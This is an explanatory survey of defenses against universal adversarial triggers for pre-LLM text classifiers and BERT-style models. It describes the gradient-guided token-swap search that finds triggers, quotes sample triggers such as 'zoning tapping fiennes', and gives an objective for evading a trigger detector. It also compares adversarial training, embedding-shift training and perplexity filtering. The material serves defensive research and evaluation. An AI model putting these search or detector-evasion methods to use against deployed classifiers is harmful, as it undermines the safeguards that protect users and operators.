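# Defenses against universal text triggers before large language models

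## What a universal trigger does and what a defense must withstand

A universal trigger is a short, fixed sequence of words that pushes a text classifier toward one chosen wrong answer on almost any text that contains it. An attacker who has found one can reuse it without studying each new text. For example, adding one three-word trigger to the start of thousands of film reviews makes a classifier label most of the favorable ones unfavorable.

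The idea came from image recognition. In 2017, researchers showed that a single faint pattern could fool an image classifier when added to most photographs (recounted in Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021, *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*). Text versions followed in 2019, aimed at the classifiers in use before large language models: convolutional networks, recurrent networks and models similar to BERT, a pretrained language encoder from Google. A few research groups then built defenses for these classifiers.

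### From words to a label

A text classifier assigns a text a probability for each label in a fixed set, such as "positive" and "negative". It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up an embedding for each token. An embedding is a list of a few hundred numbers, and words used in similar ways have similar embeddings. A convolutional network slides small filters over neighboring embeddings and typically keeps only each filter's strongest response. A recurrent network processes the tokens in order and updates a running summary. BERT relates every token to every other token. A final layer turns the result into probabilities.

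Training a classifier requires a measure of its error, called the loss. This is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Training computes the gradient of the loss, meaning how fast the loss changes as each of the network's weights changes, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The same calculation also yields a gradient for the embeddings of the input words, which the attacker uses to change the words while leaving the weights fixed.

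### The objective and the search

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, set the problem up as follows. The attacker picks a target label $L$, the wrong label that the classifier is to give, and looks for the trigger $S$ that makes $L$ as probable as possible across a whole collection of texts. Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, the paper behind one of the main defenses, write the objective as

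$$\min_S \; -\sum_{i:\; y_i \neq L} \log f(S \oplus x_i)_L$$

Here $x_i$ is a text, $y_i$ its correct label, $S \oplus x_i$ the text with the trigger attached, and $f(\cdot)_L$ the probability that the classifier gives to $L$. The sum covers only texts whose correct label is not $L$, since the rest need no attack. Summing over many texts makes the trigger universal, because a word that flips the prediction for one review and has no effect on the others barely lowers the total.

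Words come in discrete units, so the attacker cannot slide smoothly downhill as training does. The trigger search of Wallace and colleagues swaps tokens instead:

1. Fix a length, fill the trigger with a neutral word ("the the the"), and attach it to a batch of texts.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for each trigger token's embedding, averaged over the batch.
3. For each position, estimate what every word in the vocabulary would do there. Replacing the current embedding $e$ with another word's embedding $e'$ changes the loss by roughly $(e' - e)^\top \nabla_e \mathcal{L}$.
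4. Take the most promising candidates (20 in the sentiment experiments), run the classifier with each one, and keep those with the lowest actual loss.
5. Move to the next position, then to a fresh batch, and repeat until the loss stops falling.

The estimate in step 3 takes little compute, just one short multiplication per vocabulary word, but it is crude because it assumes the loss changes linearly between words whose embeddings may be far apart. Step 4 corrects for that with a beam search, which carries several partial triggers forward at once and drops the worst. For sentiment classifiers, Wallace and colleagues found that trying more candidates per position helped greatly, while widening the beam beyond one added little or nothing.

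To compute the gradients for the search, the attacker needs access to the classifier's internals (white-box access). The attacker can then use the finished trigger without this access, and triggers often also work on classifiers that weren't used in the search.

### How much damage a trigger does

The search found the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" for a recurrent sentiment classifier. Putting those words in front of positive reviews cut the classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Putting "comedy comedy blutarsky" in front of negative reviews cut accuracy from 86.6% to 23.6%. Wallace and colleagues had barred openly emotional words, such as "awful", from the search. Longer triggers lowered accuracy more, with one word cutting accuracy on positive reviews to 46% and ten words cutting it to 13%.

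Some triggers exploit regularities in the training data. On a task where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, the single word "nobody" made one classifier label 99.43% of the pairs that do follow as contradictions. "Nobody" is also the word most strongly associated with the contradiction label in that dataset. Triggers were much less effective on pairs that really were contradictions, where they lowered accuracy by 8 to 19 percentage points on average. An average over all labels can therefore hide a class that has almost no protection.

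Le and colleagues compared the universal trigger with HotFlip, TextFooler and TextBugger, three attacks that alter each text separately. They let each attack alter two tokens per text and measured how accurate a convolutional classifier remained on two sets of film reviews, Movie Reviews (MR) and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST).

| Reviews and target label | Universal trigger | HotFlip | TextFooler | TextBugger |
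|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, target negative | 1.7% | 91.9% | 70.4% | 91.9% |
| MR, target positive | 0.4% | 48.8% | 25.9% | 46.7% |
| SST, target negative | 2.8% | 90.1% | 65.5% | 87.9% |
| SST, target positive | 0.2% | 60.3% | 34.3% | 63.8% |

The two-token limit probably helps explain why a fixed string beats attacks fitted to each text. The per-text attacks mostly replace or misspell words already in the review, and two such edits often leave plenty of evidence for the right label. A trigger instead adds new words from anywhere in the vocabulary. The per-text attacks also try to preserve the text's meaning. When Le and colleagues used TextFooler and TextBugger's similarity threshold to discard triggered texts whose meaning had changed too much, accuracy recovered to between 28% and 30%. The table therefore shows how strong triggers are when few tokens are allowed, but it does not rank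 the attacks in general.

The effect extends to longer texts. Le and colleagues trained a fake-news detector to 75% accuracy, then found a three-token trigger that cut its accuracy to 5% on real news and 16% on fake news when added to the end of an article.

### What a defender can use

Using one string for every text makes the attack efficient, but it is also a weakness. A defender can run the search first, add the resulting triggers to the training texts while keeping the texts' correct labels, and retrain the classifier. However, there is rarely just one trigger to find. When Wallace and colleagues restarted their search several times, the runs ended with similar losses, which means that several effective triggers existed.

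Defenders can also exploit the odd wording of triggers such as "zoning tapping fiennes". A language model can measure how improbable each word is in its context, so a defender can filter out the words that do not fit. However, the objective above does not require odd wording, and later attackers searched for triggers that read naturally.

A defender can also detect a trigger by its effect on the classifier instead of its wording. Two or three trigger tokens override the rest of a review, whereas the evidence for a label is ordinarily spread over many words. Detectors of this kind look for that imbalance, for instance by removing words and checking whether the label flips.

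The remaining family of defenses, which includes DARCY by Le and colleagues, exploits the attacker's search for triggers. A gradient-based search moves in the direction where the loss falls fastest, and the defender can shape the loss through training. The defender can train the classifier to respond very strongly to a few chosen tokens, called trapdoors, so that the search ends at one of them and a detector recognizes the result.

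### Measuring a defense

Retraining changes the classifier's own answers, so two accuracies describe it: clean accuracy, the share of unaltered texts that the classifier labels correctly, and attacked accuracy, the share that it still labels correctly once a trigger is present. A detector needs other measures. *RAID* (2020), a paper on detecting adversarial inputs to neural networks, gives the standard definitions, which carry over directly from images to text:

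$$\text{TPR} = \frac{\text{triggered texts flagged}}{\text{all triggered texts}}, \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{\text{harmless texts flagged}}{\text{all harmless texts}}$$

Most detectors give each text a score, and the defender sets the threshold above which a text counts as triggered. Lowering the threshold raises both the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR). The AUC is the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR for all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random triggered text scores higher than a random harmless one, so random scoring gives an AUC of 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

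A detector with a high TPR and a low FPR can still raise more false alarms than true ones when few texts carry a trigger. If 100 of 10,000 texts carry one, a detector with a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 2% flags 99 of them. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 harmless texts, so two-thirds of its alarms are false. If only 10 of the 10,000 texts carry a trigger, the same detector raises about 200 false alarms for 10 true ones. Researchers usually test detectors on a far higher share of triggered texts than a website would receive, and neither TPR nor FPR reflects that difference.

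Plain accuracy is a worse measure because, in the first example, a detector that never raises an alarm is right 99% of the time. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, therefore asked researchers to report both the TPR and the FPR, and at least the TPR at an FPR of 1%.

The AUC also needs some care, because it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. For convolutional and recurrent classifiers under the simplest attack, the AUC reported in the DARCY paper for its own method almost always equals the midpoint between the TPR and 100% minus the FPR. For example, a TPR of 97.3% and an FPR of 0.5% come with an AUC of 98.4%. An AUC calculated from yes-or-no verdicts at a single threshold, instead of from graded scores, would have this value. If Le and colleagues calculated it this way, their AUC for these classifiers adds no information beyond the TPR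 and FPR.

### Fixed triggers and adaptive attacks

All these measures depend on which triggers the tester uses. In a fixed-trigger test, the tester finds triggers on the unprotected classifier, installs the defense, and counts how many still work. In an adaptive attack, the attacker searches again, or redesigns the search, with the defense in place. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, require that the attacker know the finished defense and be limited only by the defender's stated assumptions.

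Testing a defense against fixed triggers can reveal that it fails but gives little evidence that it works, since a real attacker has no reason to keep using a string that has stopped working. Carlini and Wagner demonstrated this problem in image recognition. They rebuilt a defense that trains a classifier of handwritten digits to put manipulated images in an extra class. It caught 98.5% of the manipulated images when the attack ignored the defense. When they ran the same attack on the defended classifier, it succeeded every time, with only about 10% more distortion. The other nine detectors in their study also failed against attacks aimed at them, though one that relied on randomness was noticeably harder to defeat.

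Rerunning a standard search may not be enough either. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on "obfuscated gradients", meaning that they degraded the gradient an attacker follows but left the inputs that fool the classifier. Attacks that worked around the degraded gradients defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. The trigger search also uses gradients, so it may find nothing even when triggers exist. A useful check is to find triggers on an undefended copy and try them on the defended classifier. If they work, the search on the defended classifier failed to find triggers that exist.

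By 2020, most researchers who proposed defenses for image classifiers were testing them with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still broke all 13 published defenses they examined, nearly all of which had been tested this way. A common fault in the original tests was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. No single strategy would have worked on all 13, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive testing cannot be automated. Defenses for current language models have the same problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 recent defenses, most with success rates above 90%, although most of the original evaluations had reported rates near zero.

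For triggers, fitting the attack to the defense means changing the objective. If the defense is a separate detector, a search that consults only the classifier ignores half of the system. Carlini and Wagner's remedy for images was to add a penalty for detection to the attacker's loss. The equivalent for text is

$$\min_S \; -\sum_{i:\; y_i \neq L} \Big[ \log f(S \oplus x_i)_L + \lambda \log\big(1 - g(S \oplus x_i)\big) \Big]$$

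where $g$ is the probability that the detector gives to the presence of a trigger and $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares about escaping it.

This assumes that the attacker knows $g$. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, justify the assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when the opponent knows its design. They let a defender keep a small secret, like an encryption key, if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. A trapdoor token could be easy to replace, but whether an attacker can extract it has to be tested. Le and colleagues tested DARCY against attackers with several degrees of knowledge.

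Almost all of this early experience comes from images, where an attacker can adjust every pixel slightly. A three-token trigger gives the attacker far fewer options, so a defense that would fail for images might conceivably hold for text. Finding out requires an adaptive attack, because a test with a fixed trigger cannot show whether the defense would withstand an attacker who adapts to it.

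## Retraining the classifier on triggers that have been found

The most direct defense is to run the trigger search first and retrain the classifier on what it finds, keeping each text's true label. A favorable film review that now starts with "zoning tapping fiennes" keeps the label "favorable", so training penalizes the classifier whenever it obeys the trigger. Researchers call this adversarial training. With $\theta$ for the classifier's weights and $\mathcal{T}$ for the set of triggers found so far, it minimizes

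$$\sum_i \Big[ -\log f_\theta(x_i)_{y_i} \; - \; \log f_\theta(S_i \oplus x_i)_{y_i} \Big], \qquad S_i \in \mathcal{T}$$

The first term keeps clean accuracy up, and the second rewards the classifier for giving the right label despite the trigger.

A defender can search once and leave $\mathcal{T}$ fixed. The alternative is to alternate: search, retrain, search again on the retrained classifier, add what turns up, and repeat. Alternation approximates a harder goal, which is to do well against the worst trigger that exists for the current weights:

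$$\min_\theta \; \max_S \; \sum_i -\log f_\theta(S \oplus x_i)_{y_i}$$

*Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) described the equivalent problem for image classifiers, where alternating between training the classifier and updating the attack takes little computation. Each training step updates the weights once, then updates the pattern shared across images with a single gradient step. Every change to a text trigger requires another round of the word-swapping search, which takes more computation, so defenders of text classifiers search only at intervals.

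### Why unlearning one trigger can leave others

In an invented example, a classifier gives every word a weight, adds up the weights, and calls a review favorable if the total is above zero. A typical favorable review totals +3. Three irrelevant words have large negative weights because of accidents in the training data: "gasket" has −5, "plinth" −4.5 and "turnip" −4. A search for a one-word trigger finds "gasket", which lowers the review's total to −2.

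The defender now adds favorable reviews that begin with "gasket", and training raises the word's weight to about 0. None of the new reviews contains "plinth", so the word contributes nothing to their totals and training on them leaves its weight unchanged. When the attacker searches again, "plinth" lowers the review's total to −1.5, and the attack works as before. Two more rounds of retraining would stop "plinth" and "turnip" from working, but a three-word trigger needs an average weight only slightly below −1 per word, and far more words meet that condition.

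The weights of some of those words are justified. If "awful" has a weight of −2, "awful awful awful" also flips the classification of a typical favorable review. Training the classifier to disregard "awful" would block this trigger but cause errors on reviews that call a film awful.

In real networks, unlike in this toy model, words share most of the weights, so retraining on one trigger can also weaken similar ones. But it can instead teach the classifier a shortcut, such as ignoring the first three positions. The classifier resists the old trigger in both cases. To find out which happened, the defender has to search for new triggers or test the old one in a new position.

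### Retraining once on a fixed set

Verma and Agarwal (2024), in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, tested the one-time version on ELECTRA-small, a classifier with BERT's architecture but a different pretraining method. It was tested on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the first sentence (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). They found single-word triggers on ESIM, an older recurrent model, rather than on ELECTRA itself, and put them in front of the hypotheses. The words included "nobody" for pairs labeled entailment, "cats" for neutral pairs and "joyously" for contradictions.

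They then trained ELECTRA for one more pass over 6,000 pairs, half of them with a trigger. The table gives its accuracy in percent for each true label.

| Test pairs | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining, no trigger | 90.2 | 86.7 | 91.1 |
| Before retraining, with trigger | 25.8 | 25.8 | 83.6 |
| After retraining, no trigger | 88.9 | 84.8 | 91.2 |
| After retraining, with trigger | 90.1 | 87.5 | 92.0 |

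A small amount of extra training undid nearly all the damage and lowered clean accuracy by at most two points. But Verma and Agarwal retested the classifier on the same challenge set and report no new search, so this is a fixed-trigger test. There are plenty of other words for a new search to find. *Bypassing DARCY Defense* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2024) lists five more single words for ESIM on the same kind of task: "tall", "spacecraft", "aunts", "crying" and "helpless". Each one cut ESIM's accuracy on entailment pairs from 91% to below 5%.

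The last two rows of the table show that, after retraining, the classifier did slightly better with a trigger than without one for all three labels, by 0.8 to 2.7 points. Chance may explain some of this. But if the retraining data paired each trigger with the label it was meant to attack, as the examples in the paper do, then "nobody" at the front of a hypothesis became evidence for entailment, and the classifier would have replaced one shortcut with another. Verma and Agarwal don't report testing "nobody" in front of contradictions, which would settle the question.

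An earlier experiment shows how a good result on the original attack can come from a shortcut. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) attacked systems that answer questions about a paragraph by adding a sentence to the end of each paragraph that resembled the question but contained a fake answer. Each sentence was written for a specific question, so these were not universal triggers, but like universal triggers they added text and left the original intact. Jia and Liang then retrained one system on paragraphs with such sentences. After retraining, its F1 score under attack, which measures the overlap between the given and the correct answer, rose from 34.8 to 70.4, close to the 75.1 it reached on clean paragraphs.

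Jia and Liang then changed the attack superficially, using a different list of fake answers and putting the added sentence at the beginning of the paragraph. The retrained system scored 39.2, barely better than the original system's 34.3. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and avoid certain names. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) confirmed the drop and reduced it by making the added sentences in the training data much more varied. Such variety makes a shortcut harder to learn, and a defense against triggers can vary the triggers' words, length and position.

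### TUNAS: searching throughout training

Alternating search and retraining also had limited success with image classifiers. *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017) trained a network to produce universal patterns against a classifier, retrained the classifier on them, and repeated the cycle for many rounds. In every round, the classifier learned to handle nearly all the patterns it had just seen. But new attacks in the final round were only 25% less successful than in the first, and neither the attacks nor the classifier improved after that.

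The best result for text comes from Lin, Liu and colleagues, in *Training NLI Models Through Universal Adversarial Attack*, presented at a Chinese computational linguistics conference in 2023. Their method is called TUNAS, for "Training with UNiversal Adversarial Samples". They worked with SNLI and MNLI, a similar dataset that covers more genres. Unlike a universal trigger, which adds words to the hypothesis, their attack replaces the whole hypothesis with a fixed string. The attack succeeds when the classifier labels the string as entailed by a premise. For example, one large model labeled "a exceeds lowly herein1974" as entailed by every premise in the SNLI validation set.

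Lin and colleagues chose replacement because of Jia and Liang's result. They expected a classifier trained on added strings to learn to ignore the place where the strings appear. The training loop runs as follows:

1. At 40 evenly spaced points during training, search the current classifier for strings of five to seven words. The search is a variant of the one by Wallace and colleagues, starts from ten different hypotheses, and returns the 50 best strings from each start.
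2. Discard every string that fools the classifier on less than a third of the premises.
3. Train on the ordinary sentence pairs as usual.
4. At a random 30% of the training steps, also train on an equal number of premises paired with the surviving strings, all labeled neutral.

Lin and colleagues attacked six models from the BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa families, and the average string succeeded on more than 79% of premises for each model. They hardened only BERT-base and BERT-large, then tested them with an adaptive attack by running the search again on the hardened classifiers. The average success rate fell below 5%, and more than 80% of the new strings succeeded on less than 10% of premises.

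An attacker would use the best string, though, not an average one. The next table shows clean accuracy and the best string's success rate, both in percent. For MNLI, it gives separate success rates for test pairs from the same genres as the training data and for pairs from different genres.

| Classifier and dataset | Clean accuracy, before → after | Best string, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, SNLI | 89.6 → 89.2 | 100 → 32.4 |
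| BERT-large, SNLI | 91.9 → 91.9 | 100 → 27.2 |
| BERT-base, MNLI | 84.0 → 83.6 | 99.4 / 98.7 → 28.1 / 33.4 |
| BERT-large, MNLI | 86.3 → 86.6 | 99.4 / 99.0 → 27.3 / 38.6 |

The remaining success rates, between 27% and 39%, are close to the cutoff in step 2, possibly because the loop stops training on a string once its success rate falls below a third. A lower cutoff might reduce the rates further, but Lin and colleagues don't report trying one.

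Some of the attacks that still succeed may also be cases where the classifier's answer is correct. The most effective string against the hardened BERT-base on SNLI was "human person played outside." SNLI's premises describe photographs, some of which show people playing outdoors. Lin and colleagues label every string neutral because no string can follow from all premises, but a string can still follow from some of them.

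Lin and colleagues ran two further tests of whether the classifiers had learned something general. In the first, the hardened models also resisted strings of other lengths, up to 23 words. In the second, to find grammatical sentences that fool the classifier, they tried real hypotheses from the dataset and kept the 300 most successful. This search needs no gradients, so it would expose a defense that merely made the gradients useless to the attacker. Hardening reduced the attack's success by 31% for BERT-base and 21% for BERT-large on SNLI, a much smaller improvement than for nonsense strings, the kind used in training.

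Some evidence also suggests that the hardened classifier relies more on meaning. Lin and colleagues searched for the string that each model scored as best entailed by a single premise, "A young man is standing staring at something." Starting from the hypothesis "A young man has his eyes open", the search ended at "sts human individual has bodily eyes encounteredrricular" for the ordinary model and "an young man has his eyes open." for the hardened one. Over 200 such comparisons, human judges who expressed a preference found the hardened model's string more closely related to the premise 84% of the time.

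### A hundred rounds on film reviews

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) alternated between searching for triggers and retraining a classifier on the ones they found. Each trigger was three words placed in front of a film review from the SST dataset. They don't name their classifier, but they built on the code of Wallace and colleagues, which trains a simple recurrent network for this dataset, according to the copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms. In each of 100 rounds, they searched for triggers that make the classifier label negative reviews as positive, attached them to training reviews, and trained for up to five passes over the data. The whole process took about two hours.

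| Training data after the first round | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 82.5% | 3.0% |
| Original reviews, plus triggered copies of 60% of them | 78.7% | 32.9% |
| Original reviews, plus triggered copies of all of them | 78.0% | 32.9% |
| Triggered copies only | 83.9% | 48.8% |

Even the best version gets more than half of the attacked reviews wrong. The abstract gives the improvement as 12% to 48%, which does not match the table. The 12% seems to come from another experiment in the paper, in which Arockiaraj and colleagues restricted the search to natural-sounding triggers and did not retrain the classifier.

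The number of rounds matters. In shorter runs of 20 rounds, attacked accuracy ended between 11% and 23%. The final figures from these runs don't support Arockiaraj and colleagues' observation that attaching triggers to a larger share of the reviews seemed to help. With five passes per round, attacked accuracy was 21.0%, 23.1%, 15.7% and 17.1% for shares of 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. Results also fluctuated considerably from one round to the next.

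Arockiaraj and colleagues were surprised that leaving out the original reviews gave the best result, and suggest that the triggers make the training data more diverse. Another possible explanation is the shortcut from Jia and Liang's experiment. If every training review begins with three misleading words, a classifier can ignore the first three words without losing accuracy. Ignoring them causes errors when the original reviews are included, because the opening words of those reviews are informative. Moving the trigger to the end of the review would distinguish the two explanations, but the paper does not report such a test.

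The table's "clean accuracy" also needs correcting, because it almost certainly covers negative reviews only. Every accuracy in the table corresponds to a whole number of reviews out of 428 (48.8% is 209, for example), and elsewhere the paper reports an accuracy on negative reviews alone of 0.892523, which is 382 out of 428. The rise in clean accuracy from 82.5% to 83.9% therefore amounts to six negative reviews. A classifier that had only become more likely to answer "negative" would improve in both columns, and the effect on positive reviews is unknown.

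### What could explain the gap

TUNAS reduces the attack's success to below 5%, while the hundred rounds of retraining by Arockiaraj and colleagues leave it at about 51%. Much of this gap arises because the TUNAS figure is an average over 500 strings, including weak ones, whereas the figure from Arockiaraj and colleagues is for film reviews and a trigger chosen for its strength. The strongest attacks on TUNAS succeed 27% to 39% of the time, which differs from 51% by less than a factor of two.

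The TUNAS task is also easier to learn. Its strings replace the hypothesis, so the right answer is always "neutral", and a classifier can reach it by detecting that the string has little to do with the premise. A trigger in front of a film review leaves the review in place, so the classifier has to find the evidence in the review and give it more weight than the trigger.

The trigger words make this harder. Unlike Wallace and colleagues, Arockiaraj and colleagues allowed openly emotional words, and their search found triggers such as "vividly thought-provoking captivating". Like "awful" in the invented example, "captivating" is a word that a sentiment classifier has good reason to react to. Retraining can reduce that reaction only so far before the classifier gets worse at classifying ordinary text.

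Other differences between the experiments may also help explain their different results. TUNAS hardened pretrained BERT models on large datasets (MNLI has about 393,000 training pairs), while the SST experiment had 8,544 training reviews and probably used a small recurrent network. TUNAS also collected up to 500 strings in each of its 40 searches. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

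A third study, *Hardening Modern Pre-trained NLP Models Against Backdoors* by Shen, Liu and colleagues, combines features of both. The researchers inserted triggers into reviews, as Arockiaraj and colleagues did, but hardened BERT-style models. They call these triggers "natural backdoors" because the triggers work like phrases that an attacker can plant in a model's training data, although nobody planted them. They alternated between searching for triggers and retraining, using only two passes and a small share of the original data (5% for the two film-review datasets).

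Their main finding is that hardening made the classifier resistant to triggers near the lengths it had trained on but left it vulnerable at other lengths. They attacked a classifier of long IMDB film reviews with triggers from a new search and averaged the success rate over all lengths from 1 to 64 tokens, which gave 89% before hardening. Training only on triggers of the maximum length reduced this to 62%, and choosing a random length in each round reduced it to 56%. Training at every length worked well but took about ten times as long.

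Shen and colleagues therefore adapted the trigger length to the classifier's current weaknesses. In each round, they used a binary search to find the shortest trigger that still succeeded more than 80% of the time, then trained on it. This reduced the average success rate to 12%. A BERT-style model can evidently learn to largely resist inserted triggers, so insertion alone does not explain the weak result on SST. However, the 12% is again an average, and an attacker would choose the most effective length.

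Shen and colleagues also found that making it harder for triggers to get negative reviews classified as positive sometimes made it easier to get positive reviews classified as negative, so their method balances protection in the two directions. Arockiaraj and colleagues trained and tested in only one direction, so they may have missed this effect.

Shen and colleagues tested the hardened models with three search methods. Averaged over three datasets and four model types, the attack success rate fell by 60 percentage points under the search they had used for training. It fell by 46 and 44 points under two other searches, one of them from Wallace and colleagues. Retraining on triggers of random length from the Wallace search reduced the success rate less, by 24 to 36 points. Clean accuracy fell by 0.8 points on average. A defender who tests only with the search used in training will therefore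 overestimate the protection.

### Training against small shifts in embedding space

A different kind of adversarial training avoids the search for words altogether. It shifts the words' embeddings by a small amount in whatever direction hurts the classifier most, and trains the classifier to give the right label anyway. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, write the goal as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

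Here $X$ holds the embeddings of a text's words, $\delta$ is the shift, $\epsilon$ limits its size, and $L$ is the loss. Because embeddings are continuous, ordinary gradient steps can find a harmful shift. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \left( \delta_t + \alpha \, \frac{g(\delta_t)}{\|g(\delta_t)\|} \right)$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the shift and $\alpha$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi$ pulls the shift back whenever it exceeds the limit. With $K$ steps per batch, PGD requires $K$ passes through the network for a single update of the weights, which is expensive for a large model.

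Two variants make better use of these passes, since each pass can also yield the gradient for the weights with almost no extra computation. FreeAT updates the weights after every step of the shift, but each new shift then relies on a gradient from weights that have since changed. FreeLB keeps the weights fixed for all $K$ steps, averages the $K$ gradients, and updates once, so the classifier trains on every intermediate shift as well as the last.

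Zhu and colleagues designed FreeLB to improve accuracy on ordinary text, not to stop an attacker. It raised BERT-base's average score on a standard set of language tasks from 78.3 to 79.4. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016), which brought the technique to text, states that it was "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary", since a shifted embedding corresponds to no actual word.

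Zhu and colleagues' adversary can reach points between words that no text can produce, which is why they call it "strictly stronger" than one that edits text, but the limit $\epsilon$ keeps it close to the words already in the text. A trigger instead adds new embeddings, from anywhere in the vocabulary, and leaves the existing ones unchanged. For a 20-word review, $\delta$ consists of 20 small shifts, and no choice of them can turn it into a 23-word review. A classifier's output can therefore stay stable under such shifts and still change sharply when "zoning" is added.

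Peng and colleagues tested all three methods with triggers from IndisUAT, their search for triggers that DARCY's detector does not flag. They used the datasets SJ, which separates subjective from objective sentences, and AG News, which sorts news into four topics. The table shows accuracy under attack, in percent. Clean accuracy was between 84% and 95% throughout.

| Classifier and dataset | No hardening | PGD | FreeAT | FreeLB |
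|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, SJ | 7.7 | 61.5 | 55.5 | 66.3 |
| Recurrent, AG News | 52.6 | 78.3 | 79.1 | 79.8 |
| Convolutional, SJ | 12.1 | 35.7 | 48.0 | 29.5 |
| Convolutional, AG News | 26.2 | 59.6 | 54.2 | 42.5 |
| BERT, SJ | 48.8 | 43.8 | 42.7 | 44.1 |
| BERT, AG News | 32.9 | 44.6 | 58.5 | 19.4 |

The training appears to help recurrent and convolutional classifiers, sometimes a great deal. For BERT, it made results slightly worse on SJ and had no consistent effect on AG News. On AG News, FreeAT and FreeLB, two closely related methods, are 39 points apart, and FreeLB's 19.4% is below the 25% expected from guessing among four topics. This gap seems due more to chance in the particular triggers than to a difference between the methods.

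The improvements are hard to interpret without knowing where the triggers came from, and Peng and colleagues never say that they searched for new ones for each hardened model. Three of the six accuracies in the "no hardening" column (7.7, 12.1 and 52.6) are identical to those that the paper reports elsewhere for models protected by DARCY. Peng and colleagues may have found the triggers on DARCY's models and reused them, or the column may not show unprotected models. If they reused triggers, the recurrent models' high accuracies are little evidence that those models would withstand a new search, while BERT's low accuracies are failures either way. The paper's text also gives BERT's loss of accuracy on AG News as 44.2 to 68.1 points, which omits the 34.0-point loss with FreeAT.

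Studies of other kinds of added text support the pessimistic reading. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) applied embedding-level adversarial training to BERT and tested it on Jia and Liang's distracting sentences. Scores rose, but mainly because the model had become better at answering questions in general. Training on real words doesn't necessarily carry over to triggers either. Shen and colleagues found that new triggers still succeeded 92% of the time on average against film-review classifiers trained to resist attacks that replace individual words.

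The clearest recent comparison is *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026). It studies models that score text, including a BERT-based search model and a reranker, which reorders search results by relevance. One of its attacks inserts an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage and succeeds if the score goes up. The corresponding defense adds a penalty during training whenever an inserted sentence raises the score.

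Without hardening, the inserted sentence raised the score assigned by the reranker in 21.1% of cases. The rate was 20.1% after PGD training and 21.8% after training on gradient-guided word swaps, but only 0.2% after training on inserted sentences. The BERT-based search model showed the same pattern less strongly, with rates of 31.2% before hardening, 28.2% after PGD training and 10.2% after training on insertions. Training the reranker on insertions did not make it harder to fool with word swaps. Combining all the methods protected well against insertions and slowed word-swap attacks, although most of those still succeeded eventually.

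These results favor training on inserted text rather than on small shifts to defend against attacks that insert text. However, Tamber and colleagues chose their inserted sentences at random, whereas a trigger search would look for the most damaging one.

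## Filtering out text that reads unnaturally

Retraining works best against triggers that resemble the ones used in training. A filter needs no sample triggers, only a language model to pick out words that do not fit. The trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" looks easy to filter out. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) found in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* that its words occur an average of 14 times in the SST film reviews, compared with 6,700 times for the words of an ordinary review.

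### Scoring words by deleting them

These filters measure perplexity. A language model reads a text from left to right and gives each word a probability based on the words before it. For a text of $n$ words, the perplexity is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(w_t \mid w_{<t})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model's prediction of each word was, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words.

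Suppose a model gives each word of a four-word sentence a probability of 0.1, so the perplexity is 10. An attacker then inserts a word with a probability of 0.00001. If the other words keep their probabilities, the perplexity rises to 63. Deleting the odd word brings it back to 10. Deleting an ordinary word instead raises it from 63 to 100, because the odd word is then one of four words instead of one of five.

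Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, turned this into a defense:

1. Compute the perplexity $p_0$ of the whole text with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.
2. Delete each word in turn and compute the perplexity $p_i$ of what remains.
3. Give each word the suspicion score $f_i = p_0 - p_i$.
4. Remove every word whose score exceeds a threshold, and pass the rest to the classifier.

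In the example, the odd word scores 53 and each ordinary word scores −37. A defender who has some clean texts can choose the lowest threshold that doesn't reduce the classifier's accuracy on them. Without such texts, Qi and colleagues recommend a threshold of 0.

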